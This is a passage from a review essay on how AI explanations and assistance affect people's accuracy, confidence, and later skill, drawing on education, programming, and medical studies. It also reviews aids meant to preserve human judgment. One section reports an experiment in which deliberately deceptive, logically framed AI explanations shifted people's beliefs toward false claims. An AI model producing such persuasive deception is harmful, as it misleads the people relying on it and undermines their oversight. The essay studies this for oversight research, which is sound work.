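Explanations that argued only for the AI's answer lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, and those that covered the alternatives raised it. The experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AIs, so the type of explanation may not have caused the difference. A direct test would give one group of students the AI's comments on every option in an LSAT question and another group only its comment on the option the AI chose.

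The size of the LSAT effect is also uncertain. Each group had 20 students, and all saw the same four AI errors. Students with explanations corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers, compared with 22 of 80 for those without. A different set of four errors might have been much easier or harder to spot. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one is presumably a mistake.

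By contrast, an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which supplied the expert explanations, found that explanations made people agree with an AI more whether or not it was right. The results may differ because ChatGPT-5 wrote better explanations than were available then. Even so, the students who read its explanations missed more than half of its errors.

### Lies that follow logically

If readers can check an explanation's logic more easily than its facts, bad logic should make a false explanation less persuasive. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) examined this with 589 people in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Participants rated statements such as news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw AI feedback that was sometimes deliberately wrong, and could then revise their ratings. Some people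 saw only a label, "true" or "false", and others also saw reasons written by GPT-3.

Labeling a false headline as true raised people's belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Labeling a true headline as false lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72.

The researchers then compared logical explanations, whose claims would prove the label if they were true, with illogical ones, whose claims would not. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower after illogical explanations than after logical ones (p = 0.02). For true headlines, the difference was 0.31 points and not significant (p = 0.13). The two differences are almost the same size, so they don't establish Danry and colleagues' inference that logic matters mainly when an AI defends a false headline.

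People seem to notice some invalid arguments, which fits the LSAT result. But this gives them little protection against a valid argument that starts from a false claim, like the AI's explanation in the contract example.

The paper also reports that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones. The two sets did not differ in length, reading level or tone, so those features probably don't explain the result. But part of the apparent advantage of deceptive explanations may arise because people who already lean towards the truth can't move as far in that direction. If someone rates a true headline 4 out of 5, the rating can rise by only one point after an honest explanation but can fall by three after a deceptive one.

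People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the subject believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation. Scores on a test of the tendency to reflect before answering made no significant difference. Neither self-ratings nor this test measures actual expertise, which might still help people resist deceptive explanations.

### Confidence without a test of learning

Explanations often make people surer of their answers without making the answers better. In a visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their average confidence on a five-point scale fell slightly, from 3.66 to 3.61. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy fell slightly to 48.8%.

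Explanations raised medical students' certainty from 84.0% to 88.6% even when the AI was wrong. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, laypeople's confidence in wrong answers similarly rose after research. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists were also more confident in their diagnoses with an AI that gave explanations than with one that didn't.

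The primary care doctors are a partial exception. Written explanations didn't make them more accurate than the AI's verdict alone did, but may have helped them recognize which of their answers to doubt. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. For laypeople, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. Someone who already has a diagnosis in mind can use an explanation to test it, but a layperson may have nothing to compare the explanation with.

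These comparisons can't show whether people learned from the explanations, because they measured judgments on cases for which the AI had just given advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues came closest to removing the AI's help. Some participants saw its advice, gave a verdict, and then reconsidered that verdict with the advice hidden. But they were still looking at the same photograph, so a layperson who called the mole harmless the second time may have remembered what the AI had said rather than learned to recognize harmless moles.

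## Tests of people after AI help is withdrawn

To find out what people can still do without AI, researchers randomly assign some to practise with it and others to practise alone, then test everyone without it. If those who practised with AI score lower than the others, that is a sign of dependence. They may be dependent even if they scored well during practice or improved on their own earlier scores.

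People may score low on the final test because they have lost a skill they once had (deskilling), as an experienced doctor might, or because they never acquired it, as might happen to a student who copies answers. Most of the randomized experiments were done with learners, while the evidence on deskilling comes mainly from people at work, where researchers have less control.

### Two chatbots in mathematics classes

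*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports a study of nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The study covered about 15% of a semester's mathematics in grades 9 to 11. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. The students practised, then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards grades.

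The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. One group had only the textbook and course notes. A second also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. The third had a chatbot built on the same model but instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers gave this chatbot the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes and advice on responding to them.

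| | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot restricted to hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The chatbot rows add each chatbot's estimated effect to the textbook group's average. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by 5.4 points, or 17% of the textbook group's average. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true loss could be from about 1 to 10 points. The restricted chatbot more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged, so it prevented the harm without teaching students measurably more than the textbook did.

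The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* suggests that the plain chatbot did harm by letting students avoid the work rather than by teaching them wrong methods. When the researchers repeatedly asked the chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its logical errors lowered students' practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, although students should have found these easier to catch. The most common message from students was "What is the answer?"

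This is good evidence that students copied, but weaker evidence that the chatbot's mistakes did no lasting harm, because the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect on the exam. The arithmetic result is also directly relevant to oversight, because the students had to decide whether to accept answers that were wrong about half the time, and they seem to have accepted even mistakes they knew how to find.

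Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, although copying from it had reduced their learning. Students with the restricted chatbot thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. Both chatbots narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but the gap returned in the exam.

Unlike the plain chatbot, the restricted one withheld answers and had the correct solutions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. This matters for overseers because they can tell any AI to give hints, but they can't supply it with the correct solution to a question that no expert has settled.

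Other research has found that hints can improve learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly gave 274 people hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help with mathematics problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though the two hint groups did not differ significantly. Hints may have added nothing in Bastani and colleagues' study because the textbook group had notes and a fresh lesson to draw on.

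*The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) argues that the effect of AI depends on when students use it. It recommends keeping AI out of the first attempt at a problem and the final test, and allowing hints and worked examples in between. This fits the classroom research on productive failure. The paper's rule of thumb is that students are using AI at the wrong stage if it makes the task feel effortless. The warning is sensible, but students in the study by Bastani and colleagues kept working with the restricted chatbot and still learned no more than the textbook group.

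### Giving up

A person who does badly without AI may have lost some ability or stopped trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people solved 12 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone.

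The second experiment repeated this with 667 people, 11 practice problems and a short test beforehand. In the third, 201 people answered reading questions like those in the SAT, an American college admission test. They answered five with or without AI, then three without it.

People could skip any problem, and the researchers used skips to measure giving up. Pay was fixed and wrong answers carried no penalty, so guessing had no downside except a little effort. In the reading experiment, an answer given in under five seconds also counted as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. The table gives results for the final three problems. The last column is calculated from the other two.

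| Experiment | Practice | Solved | Skipped | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | With AI | 57% | 20% | About 71% |
| | Alone | 74% | 11% | About 83% |
| Second, fractions | With AI | 71% | 10% | About 79% |
| | Alone | 77% | 7% | About 83% |
| Third, reading | With AI | 76% | 8% | About 83% |
| | Alone | 89% | 1% | About 90% |

The 17-point loss in the first experiment is not reliable evidence by itself. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people who practised alone but only six of the 191 who practised with AI, since anyone with AI could pass by copying its answers. If both groups began with the same share of people who would have been excluded without AI, about 44 of them stayed in the AI group. If all 44 scored zero at the end, the rest of that group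 averaged about 75%, the same as people who practised alone. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the exclusions could explain the whole loss.

Liu and colleagues recognized the problem, and in the second experiment they excluded people based on the pre-test, which everyone took without AI. They also gave the people practising alone a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups saw the screen change. The loss shrank to 6 points but remained statistically significant (p = 0.019). This is the best of the three estimates for fractions. In the reading experiment the loss was 13 points (p = 0.007), although only 168 people remained after exclusions.

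The increase in skipping was significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second (p = 0.24). Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so part of the loss in each experiment came from people who didn't try. On the problems people attempted, the gap in accuracy was about 12, 4 and 7 points in the three experiments, respectively. These figures are rough, because the people who kept trying may have been more able to begin with.

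Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. Getting answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. People who don't work alone also never find out what they can do. The experiments tested neither explanation. A simpler one is that people saw little reason to do the work themselves, for a fixed payment of about three dollars, once the AI that had been doing it was taken away. If so, people with something at stake might not give up as easily.

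### Asking for answers or for hints

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had mainly used it.

| Use of AI | People | Solved without AI | Skipped | Change from first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Practised alone | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

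The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who had practised alone. But people chose how to use the AI, and Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison may not show cause and effect.

The 37 people who chose not to use the AI practised in nearly the same way as the group without AI, yet scored 12 points higher. The AI can hardly have caused that difference. It probably reflects the people themselves, who were perhaps more confident or more conscientious. The gap between people who asked for answers and people who practised alone was also 12 points, so differences between the people who made each choice could be large enough to explain it. Similar scores on the first test don't rule out such differences, because that test had only three easy problems.

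People who practised alone also received more correction, because they made more mistakes and anyone who entered a wrong answer saw the correct solution. They often attempted a problem and then saw its solution, which is the sequence recommended in the productive failure approach, while people who copied correct answers did not. One of the three final fraction problems was also identical to a practice problem, so some people may have remembered how to do it. Either effect would put people who copied at a disadvantage, even if copying did no damage to their general ability to reason.

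All three experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately. It is unknown whether the loss would last until the next day or grow with months of use.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the experiment closest to oversight, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They chose their final test with supervision of AI-written code in mind. They recruited 52 programmers who had at least a year's experience with Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. All could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution.

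The programmers then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, work out what code does and explain the ideas behind the library. They did not have to write code, a skill that Shen and Tamkin expect to matter less as AI writes more code.

InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The difference in scores was significant (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference was not significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor most needs, and narrowest on reading code. The researchers had not planned this breakdown, so it is less certain than the overall result.

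The programmers who worked without AI seem to have learned from their mistakes. They typically ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some errors were specific to Trio, such as starting a function without telling the program to wait for its result. A programmer whose code works the first time can finish without understanding how Trio runs its tasks, but fixing this error requires that understanding, which the quiz also covered.

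Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people's screens and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| Use of AI | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
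| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%. The higher average is close to the 67% for people without AI, so the better ways of using AI seem to have preserved learning without adding to it. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference. An explanation seems to have helped when the programmer asked for it and used it to understand the code.

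These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods. Good programmers may ask better questions and do better on quizzes. Those who asked only about concepts may already have known enough to write the code, so a weaker programmer told to do the same might not get the same result. Bastani and colleagues' comparison of two chatbots is stronger evidence that the form of help matters, because the researchers decided which students got which chatbot.

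One difficulty with this kind of research is keeping people from using AI when they are supposed to work without it. In the first early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, about 35% of those people used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platforms and used the recordings to check for AI use. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other tools, but some may have done so, which would distort the comparison if one group cheated more than the other.

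Unlike the students in Turkey, the programmers had some idea of what they had missed. Those with AI reported learning less than those without it, and some wrote that they had been lazy or that they wished they had paid more attention to how the library worked. Experience may have helped them judge this, or the quiz may have made the gaps obvious.

### Radiologists with AI

AI can improve the work of experienced professionals even if nobody knows how it affects their skills. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to breast screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer and sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. The software also gave the radiologists advice on the scans, according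 to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

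The trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support, so it is strong evidence that AI-supported screening as a whole detects more cancers. The gain may come from better individual judgments, from sending the right scans to a second radiologist, or from both. The trial did not test whether the radiologists would later read scans better or worse without AI, and their accuracy with AI could be high in either case.

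### Endoscopists without it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to point out adenomas. The centers used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

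In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. If AI caused the decline, the doctors lost existing skill within months.

However, other changes at the same time may have contributed to the decline. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its screening program, and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. But they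 had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and they did not compare these centers with ones that had not introduced AI.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had found without AI a few months earlier. Randomized trials have found that AI raises this rate by about 8 points on average, so one might have expected about 36% with the same patients and equally careful doctors. Something seems to have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. Doctors may have become less attentive in general, but a change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern.

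The decline was uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's decline could easily be chance. The center with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average even when nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls at the best centers. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) that doctors found stayed the same.

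Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal". The Polish study is a good reason to run a randomized trial, which its authors also want, but it does not establish that AI made the doctors worse.

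Deskilling could also distort the results of trials that compare work with and without AI. If the same doctors do both, and using AI makes them less careful when they work without it, the AI will look more helpful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have inflated AI's apparent benefit in earlier colonoscopy trials. The same could be true of the Swedish trial if its radiologists read scans for both groups.

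### Losses that nobody notices

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) is a case study of an accounting firm that had come to rely on software for part of its work. As this reliance grew, accountants and managers became complacent. The accountants paid less attention to what the software was doing, checked its output less carefully and did less to maintain their own skills. Neither they nor their managers necessarily noticed the loss of skill.

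Unlike a 15-minute experiment, a case study of one firm can trace how such a loss of skill develops over years. It can't measure the loss or show that similar accountants without the software would have kept their skills. But it suggests why ordinary performance records may not reveal the loss. As long as the software works, the accounts are correct, whether or not anyone could still prepare them by hand.

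### Solving and judging

Most of these studies tested whether people could solve problems or find growths for themselves. None tested how well people judged new AI answers after practising with or without help. People who get worse at solving problems may not get equally worse at judging answers, because some answers are much easier to check than to produce.

A student who fails an exam question could still be able to judge an AI's answer to it. One practice problem in Turkey asked for the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The answer is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. A student who has forgotten how to derive it can still see that the lines are parallel, because the x and y terms match, and that the new line passes through the point, because putting in −2 and 3 gives −4 − 9 + 13 = 0.

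How much judging suffers depends on how often a judge has to solve a problem again to check an answer. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people's ability to work out the right answer fell from 77% to 71%. If people could catch errors only by working out the right answer, their error-catching rate would also fall by 6 percentage points. If only 30% of answers needed this kind of check and the rest had an easy test, the rate would fall by about 2 points.

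In other tasks, judging the AI's work takes almost the same skill as solving the problem. A doctor can check a growth that the AI has marked by looking at it closely, but to notice one that the AI has missed, the doctor has to search the bowel as if there were no AI. The layperson in the contract example likewise has to notice a missing rule. Judging could even suffer more than solving, since the widest gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz was in finding errors.

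Withdrawing the AI altogether is also a harder test than most overseers will face. Their job is to judge the AI's answer, so they will still have that answer and may lose only the explanation or critique that came with it. Someone who has practised on many AI answers might have learned what the AI's mistakes look like and still do badly at solving problems alone. Some aids designed to teach have improved people's later decisions without help, so dependence is not inevitable.

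The results on giving up may matter more to oversight than the results on skill. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments suggest that people check an AI's answer when checking seems worth the effort. If using AI makes effort feel more burdensome, people may check less even when they know how. Liu and colleagues could count every skipped problem, but a judge who gives up usually accepts the AI's answer, which is much harder to detect.

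## Experiments on aids designed to teach judgment

People who had used AI to get answers lost the most when researchers took it away. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked a simulated AI for help did worse once it was removed, but how much of the reasoning they still did themselves mattered more than how often they asked. Several research groups have tried to build aids that leave people some reasoning to do.

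### Reasons without a verdict

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed people two meals and asked which contained more of a given nutrient (carbohydrate, fat, protein or fiber). Each question depended on a single fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. The study covered eight such facts, with three questions on each. The first question measured what participants already knew, the second sometimes came with AI help, and the third measured what they had learned. The researchers simulated the AI and made it always right, but told participants that it was sometimes wrong.

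Each experiment compared one form of AI help with two kinds of practice without it. In the first, people found out only whether their answer was right. In the second, they also read a short explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". The table shows how far people closed the gap between their first score and a perfect one, so 0.5 means they closed half of it.

| Form of AI help | People | Gain with AI help | Later gain after AI help | Later gain after right-or-wrong feedback | Later gain after feedback with explanation |
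|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own decision, then verdict and explanation | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of AI help improved people's answers while they had it. Only the explanation without a verdict taught them more than right-or-wrong feedback did, and a repeat of the experiment with 270 new people gave the same result.

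Gajos and Mamykina attribute this to mental effort. Someone who reads only that avocados are fatty still has to find the avocado and work out which meal it counts towards, a step that someone who also sees the answer can skip. The idea came partly from research on navigation, in which people who saw only their position on a map learned more about the route than people who also saw arrows showing where to turn. The experiments did not measure effort directly, but the explanation fits the finding that people who enjoy demanding thinking (a trait called need for cognition) learned more from explanations alone than other people did (0.39 compared with 0.26).

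No single experiment compared explanations with and without a verdict, so the conclusion depends on comparing different groups of people. The display also drew attention to the explanation when there was no verdict and to the answer when there was one.

The second row of the table suggests that answering first is not enough. People who received feedback with an explanation also answered first and then read the same sentence, but they learned far more. The feedback told them whether they were right, whereas the people in the second row received advice from an AI that might be wrong. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may study feedback on their own answers more closely than optional advice, or take a human expert's explanation more seriously than an AI's.

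An analysis across many experiments, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), also suggests that feedback can help. When people saw AI explanations, being told the correct answers was associated with better joint performance (g = 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, this feedback made no difference. Few experiments offer it; only six of 124 did in a survey the paper cites.

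An explanation without a verdict resembles a worked example with the last step missing. In the contract example, it would state the rule on posted acceptances and leave the layperson to apply it. Evidence without a verdict also helped the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiment, but the experiment did not test what they retained.

### Deciding first

Gajos and Mamykina had expected people to learn from deciding first because earlier research had found that this practice reduced overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions, designs that interrupt quick, automatic judgments. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis in a similar way.

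The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. It also listed the ingredients it had recognized, so an attentive person could notice when the most important one was missing.

In one forcing design, people decided first and could then revise their choice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in a third, they had to click to see it. Other people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately or had no AI. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

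| | All meals | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | About 40% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | About 72% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | About 67% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the rate at which people caught the AI's errors, without lowering overall accuracy. But people without AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Forcing also seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right, so by these rough figures it would lower overall accuracy with an AI that was right more than about 79% of the time. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so making people wait half a minute may work as well as having them make an initial decision.

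According to the paper, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the average ratings show a weaker pattern. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not report significantly less trust in them or desire to use them. The evidence from individuals is stronger. The more people trusted or liked the version they used, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its oversight tools by user satisfaction could easily pick the wrong ones.

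Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing increased people's bias towards automated advice.

The meal-photograph experiment had no later test without AI. In Gajos and Mamykina's test, people who decided first learned no more than people who received only right-or-wrong feedback. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that deciding first may lead people to reflect on what they already know and stick to it, instead of combining it with the AI's information. That would protect their existing knowledge from bad advice without teaching them anything new.

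### Explaining the likely mistake

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) still showed people the AI's choice but changed the explanation. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing that option over another, which researchers call the foil. If the foil is the option a person would probably have picked, the explanation addresses the gap in that person's knowledge.

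Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One person, Natalie, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends Pilates. The ordinary explanation is that Pilates is gentle enough, serves both goals and suits her preferences. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but Pilates does more for flexibility.

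To generate the contrast, a formula first rates how well each exercise matches the person on several features: intensity, three possible goals (heart fitness, muscle and flexibility) and two preferences (indoors or outdoors, alone or in a group). It multiplies each match by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers estimated one set of weights from an exercise scientist's rankings and another from laypeople's choices. The expert's weights pick the AI's recommendation when the AI is right, and the laypeople's weights pick the foil, which is their highest-scoring exercise other than the recommendation. For each feature, the program then calculates

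difference = expert's weight × (match of the AI's choice − match of the foil).

A positive difference favors the AI's choice and a negative one favors the foil. The program drops features with no difference, so Natalie's contrastive explanation doesn't mention group activities. GPT-4 turns the remaining differences into sentences and adds everyday facts, for example that Pilates lengthens the muscles.

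The analysis covers 628 people, who each made five choices alone, then 14 with their assigned form of help, then five more alone. The AI was right in ten of the 14 cases. The final scores in the table are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Help during practice | AI's wrong choices accepted | Right afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
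| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 59% | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 58% | 47% |

People who had seen contrasts with the predicted choice later did better than those who had seen ordinary explanations, by less than half a question out of five (d = 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60, p = 0.02). During practice, they had been right 56% of the time, which was not significantly lower than the other group's 58%.

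A contrast with the person's actual first choice did not work significantly better than one with a predicted choice, although using the real choice should work better than guessing. Its advantage over ordinary explanations was not significant either (d = 0.16, interval −0.08 to 0.40). People who received the contrast with their actual choice also felt less competent and less free in their decisions, perhaps because the AI kept correcting them. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they learned.

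It is less certain that the benefit came from predicting people's mistakes. The predicted foil did only marginally better than a random one (p = 0.09), although a random exercise from the list was often a sensible option too. The comparison with people who had no AI (d = 0.65) is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the AI groups but not from the group without AI. The rule applied equally to all the explanation groups, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

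None of the explanations made people better at catching the AI's errors during practice. When the AI was wrong, people with AI help were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. An aid can therefore improve the skill people retain without helping them catch more errors while they use it. People may rely on the AI's verdict when they can see it, but still learn something they will use later without it.

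The benefit may also depend on repetition. Gajos and Mamykina's explanations implicitly contrasted the two meals, since a fact in favor of one counts against the other, but people who also saw the AI's verdict learned little from them. They saw each nutrition fact once with the AI's help, whereas people doing the exercise task applied the same few principles 14 times. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites an experiment on self-driving vehicles in which contrasts did not significantly improve understanding compared with plain answers to "why?".

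An explanation that contrasts an answer with the one people are predicted to choose resembles a productive failure lesson, except that someone else has already made the failed attempt, which saves time. For the contract question, the explanation might be that many people would answer "no" because the homeowner withdrew before the letter arrived, but the builder had already accepted by posting it.

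### Finding flaws before seeing the AI's list

Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, tested having people make their own attempt before getting AI help, on a task closer to oversight. In a 2023 data science course, 97 graduate students looked at a flawed program beside a correct one. They had to write a hint that would help the author fix the flawed program without giving away the solution.

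One group of students worked alone. A second could open a hint written by GPT-4 at any time. A third wrote their own hint, then read GPT-4's and revised theirs. The researchers deliberately used AI hints of uneven quality and warned students that the hints might be wrong or incomplete.

About 45% of the hints that students wrote alone identified none of the program's mistakes, compared with 25% when students could see the AI's hint from the start and 12.5% when they saw it only after their own attempt. The last group's hints were significantly better than those of students working alone (p = 0.01), but not significantly better than those of students who could see the AI's hint from the start.

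The 12.5% figure is for hints that students had already revised with the AI's help, so it measures assisted performance. On a test at the end of the course, students who had worked alone and those who had seen the AI's hint after their own attempt both averaged 5.7 out of 10, while those with immediate access averaged 4.8. With only 55 students in the comparison, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Many of the students working alone also seem to have made little effort, since they received credit just for finishing. Students who wrote their own hint first typically spent 28 minutes on the task in the first week, more than twice as long as the others, but only 13 minutes in the second.

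Students in both AI groups struggled to find mistakes that the AI had missed. Most were difficult logic errors, but one program rounded its result to five decimal places when the assignment said not to round. One student deleted a correct fix from a hint after reading the AI's version, which did not mention that mistake. Making their own attempt helped students use what the AI had found, but an overseer most needs to catch the errors that the AI misses.

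The task follows the order of a productive failure lesson and uses an erroneous example as its material. But unlike most judges, the students had a correct version to compare with the flawed one. They also received no feedback on their hints, so a student who missed the same mistake the AI missed might never have found out.

### How long to let someone struggle

If people should try a problem first, someone has to decide when to help. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,260 sessions in which chemistry students planned solutions with an AI tutor. The tutor followed a script of questions and had the correct answers, but was instructed never to solve the problem. The researchers counted students as stuck when they gave a wrong, vague or hesitant answer or asked for help, and as recovered if their next reply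 was completely correct.

Students recovered 39.7% of the time when they had just become stuck, but 18.8% of the time from the sixth turn onwards. The tutor's questions helped most at the start and less with each further turn, while addressing the student's error became more useful. After a scripted question had failed, 28.1% of students recovered if the tutor asked one again, and 39.8% recovered if it addressed the error instead.

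In one session, a student guessed that the average atomic mass of a mixture of two kinds of cobalt was greater than the mass of either kind. The tutor replied that an average must lie between the two, and asked how this could help find the proportions. A correct reply would show that the student had followed the correction, but not that they would avoid the mistake a week later.

These results are also observational. The tutor's response depended on the conversation, so students who received corrections may have differed from those who received questions. The 39.8% comes from only 88 cases.

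Telling a tutor to withhold answers does not settle when it should give them. The researchers gave 150 moments when students were stuck to a model told only to lead students towards the solution without giving the answer. It asked a follow-up question every time. In the real sessions, students who left early had often been asked repeatedly which concepts were relevant. Productive failure lessons avoid this by ending the struggle with a full explanation. The same policy would be harder in oversight, because this tutor, like Bastani and colleagues' restricted chatbot, relied on having the correct answers.

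### Training judges in advance

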